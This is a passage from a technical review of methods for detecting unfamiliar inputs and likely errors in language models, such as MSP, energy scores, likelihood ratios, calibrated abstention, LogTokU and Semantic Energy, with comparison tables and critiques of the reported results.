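The MSP does far worse on requests that people wrote to be unfamiliar than on held-out intents. Gangal and colleagues count unfamiliar requests as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar requests rejected at a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. On ROSTD, the MSP's FPR95 was 100%. Rounding is a likely cause, since the rate would be 100% if more than 5% of the unfamiliar requests had an MSP stored as exactly 1, tying them with the most confident familiar ones. The rate fell to 60.5% at T = 1000.

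The last row of the table uses the score

S(x) = p_1 log(p_1/r_1) + … + p_K log(p_K/r_K)

where r_i is the share of training examples in class i. Suppose three intents make up 90%, 5% and 5% of the training data. An unfamiliar request with probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) has a higher MSP than a familiar one with (0.15, 0.80, 0.05). But its distance from the training frequencies is 0, compared with 1.95 for the familiar request. The large gain on ROSTD fits the earlier finding by Kang, Setlur and colleagues that predictions on unfamiliar inputs drift towards the class frequencies. In SNIPS the intents are about equally common, so the two distances are nearly the same.

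Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) included the energy score in their experiments for *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, on four classification tasks and used texts from other tasks and collections as unfamiliar data.

| Training task | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, short film-review texts (SST-2) | 88.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
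| Sentiment, longer film reviews (IMDB) | 96.4% | 95.8% | 99.2% |
| Question types | 94.3% | 95.5% | 99.1% |
| Newsgroup topics | 88.0% | 90.4% | 96.8% |
| Average AUROC | 91.7% | 92.3% | 96.7% |

The energy score beats the MSP by only 0.6 points on average, and it is slightly worse on both sentiment tasks. The feature-based Mahalanobis score is better on all four tasks.

These unfamiliar texts differ from the training data in style as well as subject. Chen and colleagues tested the two kinds of change separately, using an improved Mahalanobis score that averages the features of all tokens and layers. The improvement raised the AUROC only from 83.4% to 83.8% on news topics absent from training, but from 69.9% to 97.6% when a classifier for short reviews was given longer IMDB reviews as the "unfamiliar" data. The longer reviews are a covariate shift, though, so most applications should accept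 them. The test didn't include the MSP or the energy score, so it doesn't show how much of their success also comes from changes in style.

### The likelihood of a whole sentence

A language model can also score a sentence by its likelihood, the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(x) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_n | x_1, …, x_(n−1))

The likelihood of the input seems closer to a measure of novelty than the MSP does, because a model trained only on familiar requests should assign low probability to others. But the likelihood also depends on the input's length and on how common its words are. A short unfamiliar sentence made of common words can be more likely than a familiar request that contains a rare name. Density models for images, such as Glow, have a similar problem.

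Gangal and colleagues adapted a correction that other researchers had introduced for DNA sequences. They trained a second "background" model on the same requests after replacing about half of the words at random, then computed

S(x) = log p_main(x) − log p_background(x)

Suppose a familiar request containing a rare name has a log-likelihood of −40 under the main model and −60 under the background model. An unfamiliar request in common words has log-likelihoods of −30 and −38. Under the main model alone, the unfamiliar request scores higher and so appears more familiar. Subtracting the background log-likelihood gives 20 for the familiar request and 8 for the unfamiliar one, which ranks them correctly.

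On SNIPS, the plain likelihood had an AUROC of 81.7%, well below the MSP. The correction raised it to between 90.0% and 94.0%, depending on how the replacement words were chosen. On ROSTD, the plain likelihood had an AUROC of 95.4%. One way of choosing the words raised this to 96.4%, but the other two lowered it to 94.7% and 93.6%. The paper's statement that the ratio always outperforms the plain likelihood is therefore false for AUROC. The best result on ROSTD, 98.2%, came from combining the correction with a model that learns a separate likelihood for each intent.

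The likelihood of a model's own answer is harder to interpret as a sign of novelty than these likelihoods, which are all computed on the user's sentence. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens has a likelihood of 0.35 and one of 50 tokens has 0.005. Averaging the log-probability per token removes the effect of length, but an answer with many equally good wordings still looks improbable. A fluent answer about an unfamiliar subject can also have a high likelihood throughout, because generation favors probable tokens.

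### Answering questions from other sources

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied a question-answering system that falls between a classifier and a text generator. It used BERT, an early transformer language model, to select a span of words from a passage as the answer. The system applied softmax to the scores of the possible spans, and the MSP was the probability of the chosen span.

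The model was trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and tested on equal numbers of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets. It answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly and between 18% and 48% of those from the other datasets, so rejecting every question from those datasets would have thrown away many correct answers.

The MSP was lower on average for unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to match the model's drop in accuracy. At an MSP of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions, so a single threshold let through too many wrong answers to the unfamiliar ones.

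To correct this, Kamath and colleagues trained a small calibrator to predict whether an answer was right. Its inputs were the five highest probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. Some of its training examples came from a second dataset, different from the unfamiliar one used in the test. The table shows the share of questions each method could answer at a given accuracy.

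| Method | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, trained on SQuAD and a second dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

More than half of the improvement at 80% accuracy required no unfamiliar examples. Removing passage length from the best calibrator's inputs lowered its coverage from 56.1% to 51.7%. Passages differ greatly in length between datasets, so the calibrator may partly have learned to recognize which dataset a question came from. The calibrator's advantage nearly disappeared when all the test questions came from SQuAD, or when none did.

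How the answers are scored also affects these numbers. In one pair of datasets, Kamath and colleagues examined 100 of the calibrator's most confident apparent errors. In 62% of them, the model had given a valid alternative answer or chosen a slightly different span from the reference answer.

The researchers also tested a version of SQuAD that includes questions the passage doesn't answer, and treated a question as unanswerable if its confidence score fell below a threshold. This was correct for 53.1% of questions with the MSP and 54.0% with the calibrator, compared with 48.9% for always choosing the most common response. The unanswerable questions look much like the answerable ones, so these scores rarely separate them.

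### Chat models on multiple-choice questions

In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024), Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh used multiple-choice questions to avoid the problem that the same answer can be worded in several ways. They gave five question sets to 14 chat models and recorded the MSP and maximum logit at the token for the chosen letter. The AUROCs measure how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones.

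They also let the models abstain. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and an abstention scored zero. Under this scoring, Chow's rule is to answer when the chance of being right is above 2/3. Most of the models were overconfident, so an MSP of 2/3 was not a safe threshold, and the researchers used 20 labeled questions to choose a threshold for each model. The last three columns give points per 100 questions.

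| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, maximum logit | Always answering | Abstaining by MSP | Abstaining by maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% | 51.7% | −112.9 | −2.7 | −1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 63.5% | 62.7% | −29.4 | −1.5 | 4.8 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 59.9% | 65.2% | 1.5 | 9.4 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% | 72.6% | 35.2 | 46.5 | 42.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 75.7% | not available | 1.7 | 27.0 | not available |
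| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% | not available | 60.0 | 65.2 | not available |

The MSP beat the maximum logit on 10 of the 12 models with available logits, averaging 64.2% compared with 62.0% for the maximum logit. As with images, keeping the overall level of the logits didn't help find errors.

Abstention improved every model's score under this penalty, but not every gain is good evidence that the MSP is useful. Falcon 7B's AUROC was close to chance, and a model with a negative score can reach zero by never answering. The gains for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B are better evidence. When a wrong answer lost only one point, the gains were much smaller. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, rose from 73.3 to 73.6.

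More accurate models also had higher AUROCs, with a correlation of 0.83 for the MSP, but calibration error showed no clear relation to accuracy. Plaut and colleagues expect error prediction to improve as models do, but their models date from 2024 or earlier, so this needs testing on current ones. The experiment also didn't label questions as familiar or unfamiliar, so it measures only how well the scores detect likely errors.

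### Treating logits as evidence

With free-form answers, a low MSP can mean that the model knows no good answer or that it knows several. In one example, a Llama 2 model asked to name a US president gave its top choice a probability of only 0.377, because many names were suitable. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the raw logits can distinguish these cases. A model's probabilities could be the same whether it has seen a question three times with three different answers or 3,000 times with the same three answers equally often. Ma, Chen and colleagues expect the logits to be larger in the second case.

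Their method, LogTokU, takes the K largest logits at each step as amounts of evidence α_1, …, α_K, which add up to α_0. It treats these as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. Two numbers follow from it:

- AU = −Σ (α_k/α_0) · [ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α_0 + 1)], which is high when the evidence is spread over many tokens (ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm)
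- EU = K / Σ (α_k + 1), which is high when there is little evidence in total

For two tokens with logits (20, 18), EU is 2/(21 + 19) = 0.05. For logits (5, 3), it is 2/(6 + 4) = 0.2. Softmax gives the top token 88% in both cases, so EU uses information that softmax discards. AU also changes because the top token has 53% of the evidence in the first case and 63% in the second.

The reliability of a token is 1/(AU · EU), and the reliability of an answer is the average over its least reliable tokens. Ma, Chen and colleagues tested how well answer reliability predicts correctness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. They compared it with other methods, including semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups. The table shows AUROCs.

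| Model | Probability | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | LogTokU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.4% | 64.3% | 49.2% | 71.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 68.4% | 72.5% | 53.7% | 79.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.4% | 69.1% | 49.5% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3 3B | 66.7% | 68.6% | 57.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.8% | 66.5% | 54.0% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 61.2% | 64.0% | 62.9% | 69.7% |

LogTokU scored 2.4 to 7.5 points higher than token entropy. Another sampling method, which adjusts the entropy for answer length, scored below chance on all six models, at 41% to 48%.

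This result is about errors. TruthfulQA would be a strange test of novelty because a model has probably seen common falsehoods many times, so its wrong answers may concern familiar subjects. The score also multiplies AU and EU, so the table can't show how much the total evidence contributes.

A second experiment used EU alone. The models labeled the emotion in a tweet and could add a second label if EU was low. The second label gained a point if it was right and could lose one if it was wrong. This rule beat the best alternative by 1.6 to 11.4 points on the paper's normalized scale. The result is better evidence that raw logits contain useful information, although the experiment still measures whether an extra answer is correct, not whether an input is out-of-distribution.

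The theoretical case is weaker. The objection to reading the energy score as a density is that adding a constant to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged. Ma, Chen and colleagues reply that the loss can be split into a term that rewards evidence and other terms that restrain the logits. But those terms add up to the same loss, so splitting it can't make one overall logit level yield a lower loss than another. Any link between that level and the model's knowledge must come from other features of training.

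### Semantic Energy

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness of semantic entropy, which is zero whenever all the sampled answers have the same meaning, even if they are wrong. When all of Qwen3-8B's answers to a question in a Chinese question set agreed, they were still wrong about 44% of the time.

Semantic Energy also groups the answers by meaning, but scores a group by the logits of its tokens. If n is the number of sampled answers and T_i the number of tokens in answer i, the uncertainty of a group C is

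U(C) = −(1/n) · Σ_(i in C) [(1/T_i) · Σ_t z(token t of answer i)]

Despite its name, this score averages the logits of the tokens the model chose, which makes it closer to the maximum logit than to the log-sum-exp energy score. If all five answers to a question agree and their tokens have an average logit of 22, U is −22. If the average is 15, U is −15, which means more uncertainty, while semantic entropy is zero in both cases.

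The table shows AUROCs for predicting correct answers. The last column covers only questions on which all sampled answers agreed, where semantic entropy has an AUROC of 50% by construction.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy | Semantic Energy, all answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese set | 71.6% | 76.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 69.6% | 74.8% | 62.1% |
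| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese set | 77.4% | 80.2% | 58.9% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 75.1% | 81.0% | 65.8% |

Semantic Energy does better than semantic entropy, the only baseline, in all four tests, and its average of 63% when the answers agree is a modest gain. The comparison doesn't show that raw logits are the reason, because the average log-probability of the tokens also varies between questions on which all answers agree, so it might separate right answers from wrong ones too.

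The formula also depends on the arbitrary level of the logits. Suppose three of five answers to one question agree, with an average logit of 22, and all five answers to another agree, with an average of 12. The values of U are −13.2 and −12, so the first answer looks more reliable. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the values of U to −19.2 and −22, so the second answer now looks more reliable. A single model's logit level is fixed after training, but the loss doesn't ensure that this level balances agreement against logit size correctly.

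Ma, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that logits behave like energies only because of implicit constraints from initialization and regularization, and that a better measure may require a different training loss.

Neither logit method has been shown to detect novelty, since both papers test only whether answers are correct. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues find the same emphasis on correctness across research on uncertainty in language models. A test for missing knowledge would need questions about facts known to be absent from the training data, matched with similar questions about facts that are present.

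### When the provider withholds the logits

These methods need access to raw logits, which a provider may not give. Plaut and colleagues could not compute the maximum logit for the two GPT models because OpenAI's interface supplied only probabilities.

Probabilities determine the differences between logits but not their overall level. A user can therefore compute the MSP from probabilities, and entropy if the interface returns enough of them, but cannot compute the maximum logit, the energy score, LogTokU or Semantic Energy.

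*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains an accessible proxy model to reproduce a hidden model's responses. It then runs each prompt and response through the proxy and treats the proxy's largest logits as evidence, much as LogTokU does. But the hidden model's responses depend only on its probabilities, so imitating them can't recover the overall level of its logits. The level of the proxy's logits, and any measure of evidence strength based on it, comes from the proxy's own training.
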